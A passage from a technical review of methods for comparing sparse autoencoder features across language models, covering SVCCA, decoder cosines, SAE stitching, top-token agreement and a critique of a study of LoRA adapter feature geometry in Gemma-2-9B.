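Neither score changes if one model's activation space rotates, and both allow different numbers of dimensions. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairing and recomputed the scores. These are some of their SVCCA results:

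| Models and layers | Latents compared | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (11) and Gemma-2-9B (21) | All that passed the filters | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-70m (3) and Pythia-160m (5) | 228 about time | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70m (3) and Pythia-160m (5) | 24 about emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-1-2B (12) and Gemma-2-2B (14) | 35 about emotions | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-1-2B (12) and Gemma-2-2B (14) | 21 about countries | 0.39 | 0.17 |

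All the results except the one for country latents were far above the shuffled scores. For the country latents, about 7% of shuffled pairings scored at least as high as the real one. Chance scores are higher with fewer latents, so the 0.83 for 24 emotion latents isn't directly comparable with the 0.59 for 228 time latents.

The matched scores describe only a minority of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and matches where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, and removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores considerably. The results are good evidence that many latents with a clear counterpart are arranged similarly in both models, but they provide no evidence about the other 80% of pairs.

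RSA scores were much lower. The two Gemma-2 models scored 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. This may be partly because most directions in a dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are almost equal and their ranks are mostly noise. SVCCA avoids this problem by dropping the weaker directions, but this also means its score can be high when the dictionaries share only their most prominent structure.

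SAE quality also affects the comparison. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on each layer of Pythia-70m, using different seeds and 100 million tokens. The average SVCCA between SAEs at the same layer was 0.376, compared with 0.70 between the two Gemma-2 models. Differences between models can't explain the lower score, because both SAEs were trained on the same model. EleutherAI's public SAEs for the Pythia models, which were trained on about 80 times as much data, kept 20–30% of pairs after filtering, compared with 2–4% for the SAEs trained on less.

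*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, both between middle layers, while the average shuffled SVCCA never exceeded 0.034. This confirms Lan and colleagues' result only for these two models.

Both studies found that latents can fire together even when their decoder directions aren't arranged similarly. In Son and colleagues' experiments, activation correlations were highest for pairs of early layers and for one pair of late layers, but SVCCA, which compares the arrangement of decoder directions, was highest for middle layers. Lan and colleagues describe sets of latent pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA of 0.03. Activation correlation and SVCCA therefore can't substitute for each other.

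### Transformers and Mamba

Activation matching can also compare models with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compares Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state, whereas a Transformer uses attention. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models and ran them on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba.

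They compared this with two easier cases, a Pythia model trained from another seed and a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. The table shows the mean best correlation for the main experiment and for two variations:

| Pythia latents compared with | Standard SAEs | TopK SAEs | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia model | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
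| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

Most of the drop in the mean from 1 to 0.681 occurs without a change of architecture. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the mean to 0.806, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. Without the first two comparisons, 0.681 could suggest that the two architectures differ a lot. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the other Pythia model.

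Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in Pythia, which may make the difference between architectures look slightly too small. Starting from Mamba's latents instead, the mean was 0.74, higher than between the two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of Mamba's layers containing simple features, which match more easily. Pythia was less similar to RWKV, a hybrid of Transformer and recurrent designs, than to Mamba, with means of 0.61 and 0.49 in the two directions.

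Latents with a correlation close to 1 were usually active on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Any two models that process the same text could have such latents, because these latents need to represent little more than the current token. Wang and colleagues' random baseline, an artificial SAE with the same number of active latents, gave correlations below 0.2, but it doesn't test whether matches arise just because both models process the same text. An SAE trained on a Mamba model with random weights would show how many matches depend on what Mamba has learned. In a related test, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and randomised versions of Pythia-70m and found very low SVCCA, with only 1% of pairs left after filtering.

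A moderate correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two latents represent different things. Latents for the same abstract theme can respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't identify any feature that exists in only one of the architectures.

### Models with shared ancestry

Raw cosine similarity is easier to justify when one model descends from another, because they start with the same coordinates, but whether they keep them depends on how much the model changes. McCann compared checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m training run. At layer 3, the Procrustes rotation between them was 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to a trace of 371 and an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version. Features that had only rotated could therefore still pass a cosine threshold of 0.7,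 yet the SAE explained −86% of the variance without the rotation and 73% with the activations rotated. The result covers one layer of one run, but it suggests fitting a rotation even between related models to check that it is close to the identity.

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In their pruning study, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on three models with SAEs trained on pruned versions of them. One method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. The other, Wanda, also takes into account how strong each weight's input usually is. The table shows the share of latents that were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7:

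| Model | Weights removed | Wanda | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 17% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 79% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 71% | 51% |

When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different seeds, only 1–4% of latents matched, far fewer than between the original and pruned models. They take this gap as confirmation that their comparisons measure real effects of pruning. But a pruned model can't plausibly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. All comparisons between original and pruned models used SAEs with seed 0, so both SAEs may have started from the same decoder directions and stayed close to them, which would explain the higher match. Borobia and colleagues don't say whether the starting weights were identical, so this explanation is a conjecture.

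Their most surprising result fits the same explanation. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents still had a match, but only 15% of the most frequent fifth did. They suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones, but a rarely active latent also gets fewer training updates, so its direction should stay closer to its starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds and found the opposite pattern, with latents that reappeared in nearly every run active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Training the SAE for the pruned model from a different seed would show which explanation is right.

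A shared start can't affect tests that apply a single SAE to both models. Borobia and colleagues applied a published Gemma 3 SAE to the pruned models. After Wanda pruning removed half of the weights, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, so the activations stayed in roughly the same coordinates. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 64 to 34,020. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a model still uses its features as before.

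Fine-tuning usually changes coordinates much less, and Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that chat models largely keep those of their base models. Lan and colleagues matched latents between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version by activation. About half of the pairs passed their filters, compared with the usual 20% or so between separately trained models, and SVCCA was 0.84. This method doesn't use raw cosines or shared coordinates, so its results independently support the view that fine-tuning preserves many features. Estimating how many features fine-tuning changes would also require the match rate between two SAEs trained on the base model as a baseline.

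## Whether matched features fire together and have the same effect

People who use a dictionary usually want to know when a feature is present and what happens if they change it, but a decoder direction gives only part of this information. Removing latent i from one token's activation subtracts the vector z_i d_i, the latent's activation times its decoder direction. Two latents with the same direction therefore have the same effect on any token where they are equally active, and different effects where only one is active.

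If the directions match only roughly, the subtracted vectors also differ. For two latents with equal activation z and cosine c, the difference has length z√(2 − 2c), which is 0.45z at c = 0.9 and 0.77z at c = 0.7.

### Decoder cosine and activation similarity in GPT-2

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. For each pair of latents, it measured the decoder cosine and how similar their activations were across text. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87). In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both latents were strongly active on the word "with" and raised the model's scores for similar next tokens.

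This is good evidence that decoder cosine can stand in for activation similarity, at least in these dictionaries. But they have only one and two latents for each of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so several latents are less likely to share a similar direction than in larger dictionaries. Also, R² measures how well one similarity predicts the other, not how high the activation similarity is. The link may be weaker between models, since fewer than half of the latents in most of McCann's comparisons had well-correlated activations, even after a rotation.

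For the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches latents across three seeds in two ways, by decoder cosine and by average activation on each of 50,000 images. Both ways of matching ranked the tested dictionary methods in the same order on each of three consistency scores. This further supports using decoder cosine to compare methods, but the rankings could agree even if the two ways of matching paired many latents differently.

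### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues also tested whether cosine similarity predicts what a latent adds to another dictionary. In SAE stitching, they take a latent from the larger SAE, with its encoder and decoder, and add its output to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE was probably already representing the same information, which the combined reconstruction includes twice.

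They added each of the 1,536 latents separately and compared the change in error with the latent's maximum cosine similarity to the smaller dictionary. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, their earlier write-up, gives the counts:

| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

A low cosine was a reliable sign of new information, because 96% of the latents below the threshold reduced the smaller SAE's error when added to it. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its closest counterpart was only 0.35. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 low-cosine latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

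A high cosine was less reliable, since only 68% of the latents above the threshold increased the error.

Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a simplified case gives a reason for it. Suppose an activation is z a, where a is the decoder direction of a latent in the larger SAE, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it with a single direction b that has cosine c with a. The smaller SAE's best reconstruction is zc b, which leaves a squared error of z²(1 − c²). Including the larger SAE's latent adds z a, so the total overshoots by zc b and the squared error becomes z²c². Adding the latent therefore reduces the error only if c² is less than ½, or c is less than about 0.71.

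In this simplified case, a latent with a higher cosine can reduce the error only if its counterpart is inactive or too weakly active. Some of the 281 exceptions may be latents whose counterparts have a similar direction but don't fire on some of the same tokens. Real activations contain many features at once, so the counts alone can't confirm this.

For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, Leask and colleagues found that adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one switched from improving reconstruction to worsening it at a cosine of about 0.4. The smaller SAE may often have used several latents to reconstruct what the larger one represented with one. If three perpendicular latents in the smaller SAE each have cosine c with a latent in the larger SAE, together they capture 3c² of its squared length, which reaches one half at c = 0.41. In that case, a fixed threshold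 of 0.7 would count many latents as new even though the smaller SAE already represents most of their information.

After identifying the overlapping latents, Leask and colleagues could swap them between dictionaries instead of adding them. They linked every pair with a cosine above the threshold and swapped each connected group together. Most swaps slightly increased reconstruction error but reduced the number of active latents. However, stitching measures reconstruction, and two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can still differ in which latents are active.

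### Agreement on the most active token

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) used a stricter test of whether latents fire together. Noël checked whether matched latents in different Gemma Scope SAEs had their highest activation on the same token, because researchers often study a latent at the token where it is most active. The matched latents were mutual nearest neighbours with a decoder cosine above 0.70.

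In two comparisons, where the median cosines were 0.90 and 0.87, only 42.7% and 38.8% of the matched latents had the same top token. Agreement rose with cosine:

| Decoder cosine | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| Above 0.90 | 60.2% | 52.3% |

Noël also compared all 15 pairs of six Gemma Scope SAEs with different widths and sparsity targets. Average agreement ranged from 30% to 48% across pairs.

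These results are compatible with the R² of 0.87 because similarity across many tokens depends on all the activations, while the top token depends only on the largest one. If one latent has activations of 10.0 and 9.9 on two tokens and its counterpart has 9.9 and 10.0, their activations are almost identical but their top tokens differ.

The same thing can happen with larger numbers of tokens. Suppose two latents are both active on the same 100 tokens out of 10,000. On those tokens, their activations have a correlation of 0.9, and each is normally distributed with a mean three times its standard deviation. Across all 10,000 tokens the correlation is 0.99, because both latents are zero on the other 9,900. But the numerically estimated chance that both are strongest on the same token is only about one half.

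Under the same normal model, agreement falls towards zero as the number of active tokens grows, because more tokens could have the highest activation. Noël observed a similar decline in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B for the study, from 18.1% to 13.9% and then 10.0% as the test text grew from 96 to 384 and then 1,536 sequences. At 384 sequences, choosing randomly among the tokens where each latent was active gave 3.5% agreement.

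Agreement of around 40% is therefore compatible with highly correlated activations, but it doesn't show that the Gemma Scope latents had them. Noël didn't report their correlations, and Leask and colleagues didn't report agreement on top tokens. Computing both measures for the same pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from near-ties and how much from latents that respond to different text.

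### Comparing effects at the same token

The choice of token also matters when comparing effects. Noël measured a latent's effect by ablation, subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation at one token and recording how much the model's next-token predictions changed. If a latent has different top tokens in two SAEs, the usual method compares its effect in two different contexts.

Noël trained six SAEs on each of two Gemma models, changing one training choice in each SAE. The six SAEs for each model started from the same weights, so latents with the same number started with the same direction. When Noël measured each latent at its own top tokens in each SAE, differences in how individual latents behaved across SAEs accounted for 7.6% of the variance in effects on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. With the same tokens for all six SAEs, these shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another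 rule for choosing common tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%.

Much of the apparent disagreement about effects therefore came from the choice of token. The result covers only latents that were active in all six SAEs on the same tokens, and the shared starting weights made their directions more similar than they would be in separately trained SAEs. Under these conditions we would expect similar effects, because ablation subtracts nearly the same vector each time. The experiment doesn't show that latents matched only by cosine have the same effect across a whole text.

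A fair comparison would involve ablating both latents on the same tokens, including tokens where only one is active. Groups of latents may be easier to compare than single ones, whose effects often vary with context. Hoang removed nine latents associated with a task that the model learned from examples in its prompt, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random groups of nine with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The same test on matched groups from two dictionaries would show whether both groups support the task. Latents with no match would need separate tests, although unstable latents tend to have weaker effects.

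### When direction and activity disagree

Feature absorption can make latents with the same direction fire on different inputs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial data in which feature 1 occurs only when feature 0 is also present. The SAE learns a latent whose decoder direction is exactly that of feature 0, but the latent is silent whenever feature 1 is present. On those inputs, another latent represents both features at once. This lowers the SAE's training loss because it needs one active latent instead of two.

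Another SAE might keep the two features separate. Its latent for feature 0 has a cosine of 1 with this SAE's latent for feature 0, but the two fire on different inputs. The two SAEs' latents for feature 1 fire on exactly the same inputs, but their cosine is only a borderline 0.71 if the features' directions are perpendicular and equally strong. Maximum cosine similarity therefore scores the pair that fires on different inputs higher than the pair that fires together.

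*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes two features that each matched a latent, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, even though the latent never fired when the feature was present. Each feature pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned a single latent for the pair. Since latent activations can't be negative, the latent detected only the other feature in the pair. Manually setting its activation to a negative value still strengthened the undetected feature in the network's output.

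These cases are mainly a reason to keep the sign of the cosine. The true cosines were close to −1, so a signed comparison would not have matched the features to these latents. Among latents that did fire, ablation tended to affect the intended feature more specifically when the cosine was higher. The correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this specificity was 0.86 across 21 matches in a well-trained SAE and 0.47 across 18 matches in a poor one.

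Patil and colleagues found the opposite disagreement in small physics networks. Across SAE seeds, matched decoder directions had an average cosine of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. Yet each latent had a counterpart in the other SAE whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81–0.86 on average. Patil and colleagues explain that the layer's activations vary mainly in about three to five of its 128 dimensions, so many different sets of directions can produce the same latent activations.

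The activation correlations need a baseline too. Each is the best of 512 candidates, and all the latents vary smoothly over the same two inputs, position and time, so even unrelated latents could correlate strongly. Patil and colleagues report a random baseline for the directions but not for these correlations. Matching latents between SAEs trained on two unrelated networks would provide that baseline.

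### Causes and effects in successive layers

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, asked whether decoder cosine can identify which latents influence one another within a model. They studied combinations of three latents in Pythia-160M:

- a state latent from the residual stream after layer 7;
- an update latent from the output of layer 8's feedforward block;
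- a target latent from the residual stream after layer 8.

They removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where both it and the state latent were active, then measured how much the target latent's activation changed. They counted the effect as strong if the average change was at least two standard deviations of the target's activation.

Of 262,735 combinations, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state latent's and the update latent's. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. In Gemma-3-4B, both cosines were below 0.7 for 53.6% of the strong effects, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 combinations, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.0%.

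This experiment tests causal connections between layers, not whether two dictionaries contain the same features. One latent can influence another without representing the same thing, so the 88% is not an error rate for matching dictionaries. It is also a percentage of combinations rather than of distinct pairs, and the same update latent and target can appear in many combinations with different state latents.

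Low cosines are common because the effect being tested doesn't depend on the target's decoder direction. Subtracting the update latent's contribution, z_u d_u, lowers the target's encoder output by z_u (w_t · d_u), where w_t is the target's row of encoder weights. If the update latent is strongly active, this reduction can be large even when d_u overlaps only modestly with w_t.

The cutoff of two standard deviations can also be easy to reach for rare latents. A target that is active at strength 5 on 1% of tokens, and zero elsewhere, has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A drop of about 1, a fifth of its usual strength, would therefore count as a strong effect.

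A high cosine was still informative. Among the 3,211 combinations in which the update and target directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all combinations. But these 3,211 combinations included only 6% of the strong effects. Linking latents across layers by cosine, as Laptev and colleagues do, can therefore find many direct connections but will miss most of the connections that this test detects. A low cosine between two latents is not evidence that changing one will leave the other unaffected.

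## A study of fine-tuning adapters that used all three measures

Fine-tuning can change how strongly a model uses its existing feature directions, or it can add new ones. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K studied this in Gemma-2-9B using maximum cosine similarity, principal angles and linear CKA, and concluded that the fine-tuned parts work in a subspace geometrically separate from the base model's features.

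### How the study worked

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap method of fine-tuning. It keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, which together form an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, so the added part can write in at most r directions. The constant α sets the scale of the added part.

Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. They changed only the attention weights, and even the largest had fewer than 0.4% as many parameters as the model. The analysis took four steps:

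1. Run the same text through the base model and the adapted model, and subtract one activation from the other at six of the 42 layers. The result is the activation change.
2. Train an SAE with 16,384 latents on these changes for each adapter and layer, which makes 24 SAEs.
3. Compare each SAE's decoder directions with those of the Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer of the base model, which also has 16,384 latents. The activation space has 3,584 dimensions.
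4. Compute linear CKA between the base activations and the activation changes.

The comparison in step 3 needs no Procrustes rotation because the adapter writes into the residual stream of a model whose original weights are frozen.

The paper treats the activation change as exactly BAx, the adapter's own contribution. This is true of the output of one adapted matrix but not of the residual stream. By layer 38, the change also includes the frozen weights' response to the adapter's changes in earlier layers. A direction found in the changes at late layers may therefore come from the base model's processing.

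### Cosine similarity at the chance level

Prasanth K reports a mean maximum cosine similarity of about 0.071 and compares it with an expected value of about 0 for random directions. Zero is correct for a single random pair, but the highest cosine similarity between a random direction and 16,384 evenly spread directions in 3,584 dimensions averages 0.066. The chance levels in the table were calculated for this report.

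| Result | Reported | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Latents with a best cosine below 0.3 | 99.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Mean principal angle (k = 256) | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66.3% | 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The median latent matches Gemma Scope no better than a random direction would. The paper describes the alignment as weak but above random, which overstates it for most latents.

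Between 0.2% and 0.6% of latents, or about 40 to 100 per dictionary, match better, with a best cosine of at least 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations from zero for a random pair, so chance is very unlikely to explain these matches. Two or three latents per dictionary exceed 0.7.

One chart title in the paper gives the share of latents with a cosine below 0.3 as about 65%, which conflicts with the table. The table must be right, because if 35% of latents had a cosine of 0.3 or more, the mean would be at least 0.105, which is higher than the reported mean.

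### Principal angles slightly below chance

Prasanth K computed the principal angles between the top 256 singular directions of each decoder. The mean angle over all 24 comparisons was 73.7 degrees. Unrelated 256-dimensional subspaces would average 76.6 degrees, so the two dictionaries overlap slightly more than chance, although the paper calls the result rigorous evidence of separation. The absence of angles below 20 degrees is no evidence of separation either, because unrelated subspaces of this size almost never have an angle below about 59 degrees.

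The extra overlap doesn't require shared features. If both subspaces lay within the same 2,500 or so of the 3,584 dimensions and were otherwise unrelated, their mean angle would also be about 74 degrees.

Prasanth K repeated the calculation with other values of k and found mean angles within 2 degrees of the original ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but the chance level changes a lot over the same range:

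| k | Mean angle by chance | Reported mean angle |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83° | About 72–76° |
| 128 | 81° | About 72–76° |
| 256 | 77° | 73.7° |
| 512 | 71° | About 72–76° |

At k = 64, the reported angle is roughly 8 to 12 degrees below chance, so the most prominent directions of the two dictionaries clearly overlap. At k = 512, it is slightly above chance. The angle is stable, so it doesn't show on its own that overlap falls from above chance to slightly below it.

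### CKA rises while the other measures barely move

These are the results for the rank-4 adapter at five layers. The paper doesn't list the cosine for two of them.

| Layer | Mean best cosine | Mean principal angle | CKA between base activations and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.071 | 74.3° | 0.35 |
| 18 | – | 72.9° | 0.08 |
| 22 | 0.071 | 72.4° | 0.19 |
| 32 | – | 74.4° | 0.55 |
| 38 | 0.071 | 74.6° | 0.67 |

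For the other ranks, CKA was about 0.05 at layer 18 and 0.67–0.69 at layer 38. The angles changed by only about 2 degrees across layers. They were smallest, indicating the most overlap, in the middle layers where CKA was lowest.

Prasanth K argues that the three measures agree and that this makes the paper's finding more reliable. The CKA range given in the conclusion, about 0.05 to 0.35, omits layers 32 and 38, where CKA was 0.55–0.69. The measures don't agree when those layers are included.

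They don't contradict each other either, because cosine similarity and principal angles compare two decoders, while this CKA compares two sets of activations and involves no SAE. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes in a study of small language models, a high CKA means that two representations organise the inputs similarly, but doesn't identify which features they share.

CKA can be high even when two sets of activations lie in perpendicular subspaces. That would happen here if the base activations varied mainly along one direction and the adapter added a proportional amount along a perpendicular direction.

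A single pattern like this could account for the late-layer result. If nearly all the variance in the base activations lies along one direction, and nearly all the variance in the activation changes also lies along one direction, CKA equals the squared correlation between the strengths along those two directions. A correlation of 0.82 is enough for a CKA of 0.67. Delisle and Tan found a dominant direction in the base activations of Gemma-2-9B's middle layers, but it is unknown whether the activation changes have one too.

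The low CKA at layer 18 isn't evidence of new directions either. An adapter could strengthen an existing feature that accounts for little of the base model's variance. The activation change would then have a cosine of 1 with an existing decoder direction, and CKA could still be near zero.

The effect of rank is also less consistent than the paper suggests. The paper reports that higher ranks gave lower CKA at layers 22 and 32. CKA did fall at layer 22, from 0.19 at rank 4 to 0.09 at rank 32, but at layer 32 it was lowest at rank 4.

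Prasanth K didn't correct CKA for its upward bias when there are few inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a representation, or shuffling how inputs were paired, raised ordinary CKA even though it destroyed the real correspondence. In Prasanth K's study, the bias would be under 0.004 with a million tokens, but with 10,000 it could matter for scores as low as 0.05.

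### What the reconstruction errors add

Prasanth K also passed the activation changes through the Gemma Scope SAEs and measured the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between a change and its reconstruction, divided by the length of the change. The error was between 1.13 and 2.46, worse than the error of 1 that always outputting zero would have given. The SAEs trained on the changes had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on 200 prompts that were in neither their training data nor the adapters'.

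The paper presents this as an improvement of 46–86% over Gemma Scope and as support for geometric separation. Gemma Scope's failure has another likely cause, however. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a similar misuse. A steering vector is a difference between activations that researchers add to a model to change its behaviour. The authors passed one through a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found three problems:

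- **The encoder's offset dominated.** The vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the learned offset b_enc largely determined which latents were active. The strongest latent had an activation of 95 on the steering vector and 89 on a vector of zeros.
- **A constant part was missing.** Normal activations contain components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder's offsets compensate for them. Subtracting two activations removes these components, and making the difference longer doesn't bring them back.
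- **Latent activations can't be negative.** A difference can include features that became weaker. Of the latents active on either set of prompts behind the steering vector, 51% were more active on the prompts that the method subtracts.

All three problems should affect activation changes too. Gemma Scope's errors were largest, at 2.15 to 2.46, at layer 5, where the changes had an average length of about 20. At the other five layers the changes were longer, and the errors were between 1.13 and 1.57. This fits with the offsets overwhelming short inputs, but length can't be the only factor, because the errors were higher at layer 32 than at layer 22 even though the changes at layer 32 were longer.

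The same problem affects another of the paper's results, that at least 93% of the latents active on the changes were inactive on the base activations. If the offsets switched many of these latents on, this percentage is weak evidence about what the adapter does.

The new SAEs reduced the error by 35–66% when the baseline was an output of zero instead of Gemma Scope. They left roughly 12% of the squared length unexplained at layer 5 and about 40% at layer 38. This is good evidence that the changes have a regular structure that carries over to new text.

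It is weak evidence that the structure uses new directions. Gemma Scope's 16,384 directions almost certainly span the whole activation space, so any activation change equals some weighted sum of them. It is still unclear whether a small number of them would be enough, and a one-step encoder built for ordinary activations can't be used to find out.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the new SAEs learned meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these designs found only three directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

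Prasanth K warns that safety audits based on Gemma Scope could miss what an adapter has added. But an auditor would normally apply the SAE to the adapted model's full activations, not to the changes alone. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested base-model SAEs on the full activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from these SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model.

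This makes it unlikely that base-model SAEs miss everything that fine-tuning changes, but the warning still partly holds. The SAEs preserved the fine-tuned model's predictions better than they captured the variance in its activations. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. These new features could include a safety-relevant one.

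### Possible reasons for the low cosines

Untrained latents could produce a median cosine at the chance level. Prasanth K trained each SAE with ten passes over about one million activation changes, while Lieberum and colleagues used four billion tokens for SAEs of the same width. The paper doesn't report how many latents were dead, and dead latents would have kept nearly random directions.

The way Prasanth K prepared the data could have added to the problem. Simon and colleagues define γ as the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that the share of latents whose encoder output is negative on all of 100,000 inputs at the start of training is

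Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 8% for γ = 3, 34% for γ = 10, and close to half for very large γ. Prasanth K divided all the changes by their average length but didn't subtract their mean, and dividing by a constant leaves γ the same. An adapter trained on one style of answer might well add a similar vector to every token, which would make γ large.

Dead latents can't be the whole explanation. If the new decoders were entirely random, the mean principal angle would be about 77 degrees rather than 74, and the SAEs wouldn't work on unseen prompts. But given the medians, at most about a fifth of the latents in any listed dictionary match Gemma Scope better than chance. Any live latents outside that fifth must point in directions that Gemma Scope doesn't closely match.

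Ordinary variation between SAEs could explain part of the low cosine. Well-trained SAEs usually remain much more similar than this despite such variation, and even the poorly matched latents in Paulo and Belrose's retrained SAEs had similarity well above chance. But agreement depends heavily on how the SAEs are trained, and two SAEs trained on only a million base activations might hardly match either. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two base-model SAEs, so the low cosine could reflect training variance, and calls that comparison a priority.

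Variation between training runs also affects principal angles, because they are computed from decoder matrices that result from SAE training. This contradicts the paper's argument that principal angles avoid the problem by using the full decoder matrices "without SAE decomposition".

The adapters may also have added new directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) provides independent evidence from the weights. It compares the leading singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, and calls a vector from the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it has a low cosine with every original singular vector. LoRA produced more of these than full fine-tuning, which mostly made small changes to the existing leading vectors. This makes new directions in the activations plausible, but it doesn't show that the latents in Prasanth K's SAEs represent them, because singular vectors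 of weights and SAE decoder directions are different objects.

Finally, a direction can look new even when it is a mixture of old ones. If an adapter changes the strength of 50 existing features by the same amount, an SAE trained on the changes could learn a single direction for all of them. If the 50 directions are perpendicular, the learned direction's cosine with each is at most 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. A feature that only becomes weaker would give a latent with a cosine of −1 to the old direction, and the paper's signed maximum would miss that match too.

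Other effects of the training method can also make shared features look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version together. They found that with the usual penalty on activation strength, many latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model were present in both models. Prasanth K's SAEs use the same kind of penalty but a different design, so they may have the same problem, but this finding doesn't show that they do.

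The cosines show that Gemma Scope contains few close counterparts of the new decoder directions, but the published results can't establish whether those directions are noise, mixtures of old features or new features.

### Experiments that would decide

Several additional measurements would narrow the possibilities:

- **The same recipe on the base model.** Prasanth K could train an SAE on a million base activations and compare it with Gemma Scope. A median cosine near 0.066 would mean that the training recipe alone can explain the result. A much higher one would point to something specific to the adapter.
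- **A second seed on the same changes.** If two SAEs trained on one adapter's changes matched each other but not Gemma Scope, their directions would be reproducible, which would make noise an unlikely explanation. The runs would need different starting weights.
- **A count of dead latents.** Removing them and recomputing the cosines and angles would show how much they contribute. Measuring how far each live direction moved from its starting point would identify latents that hardly trained.
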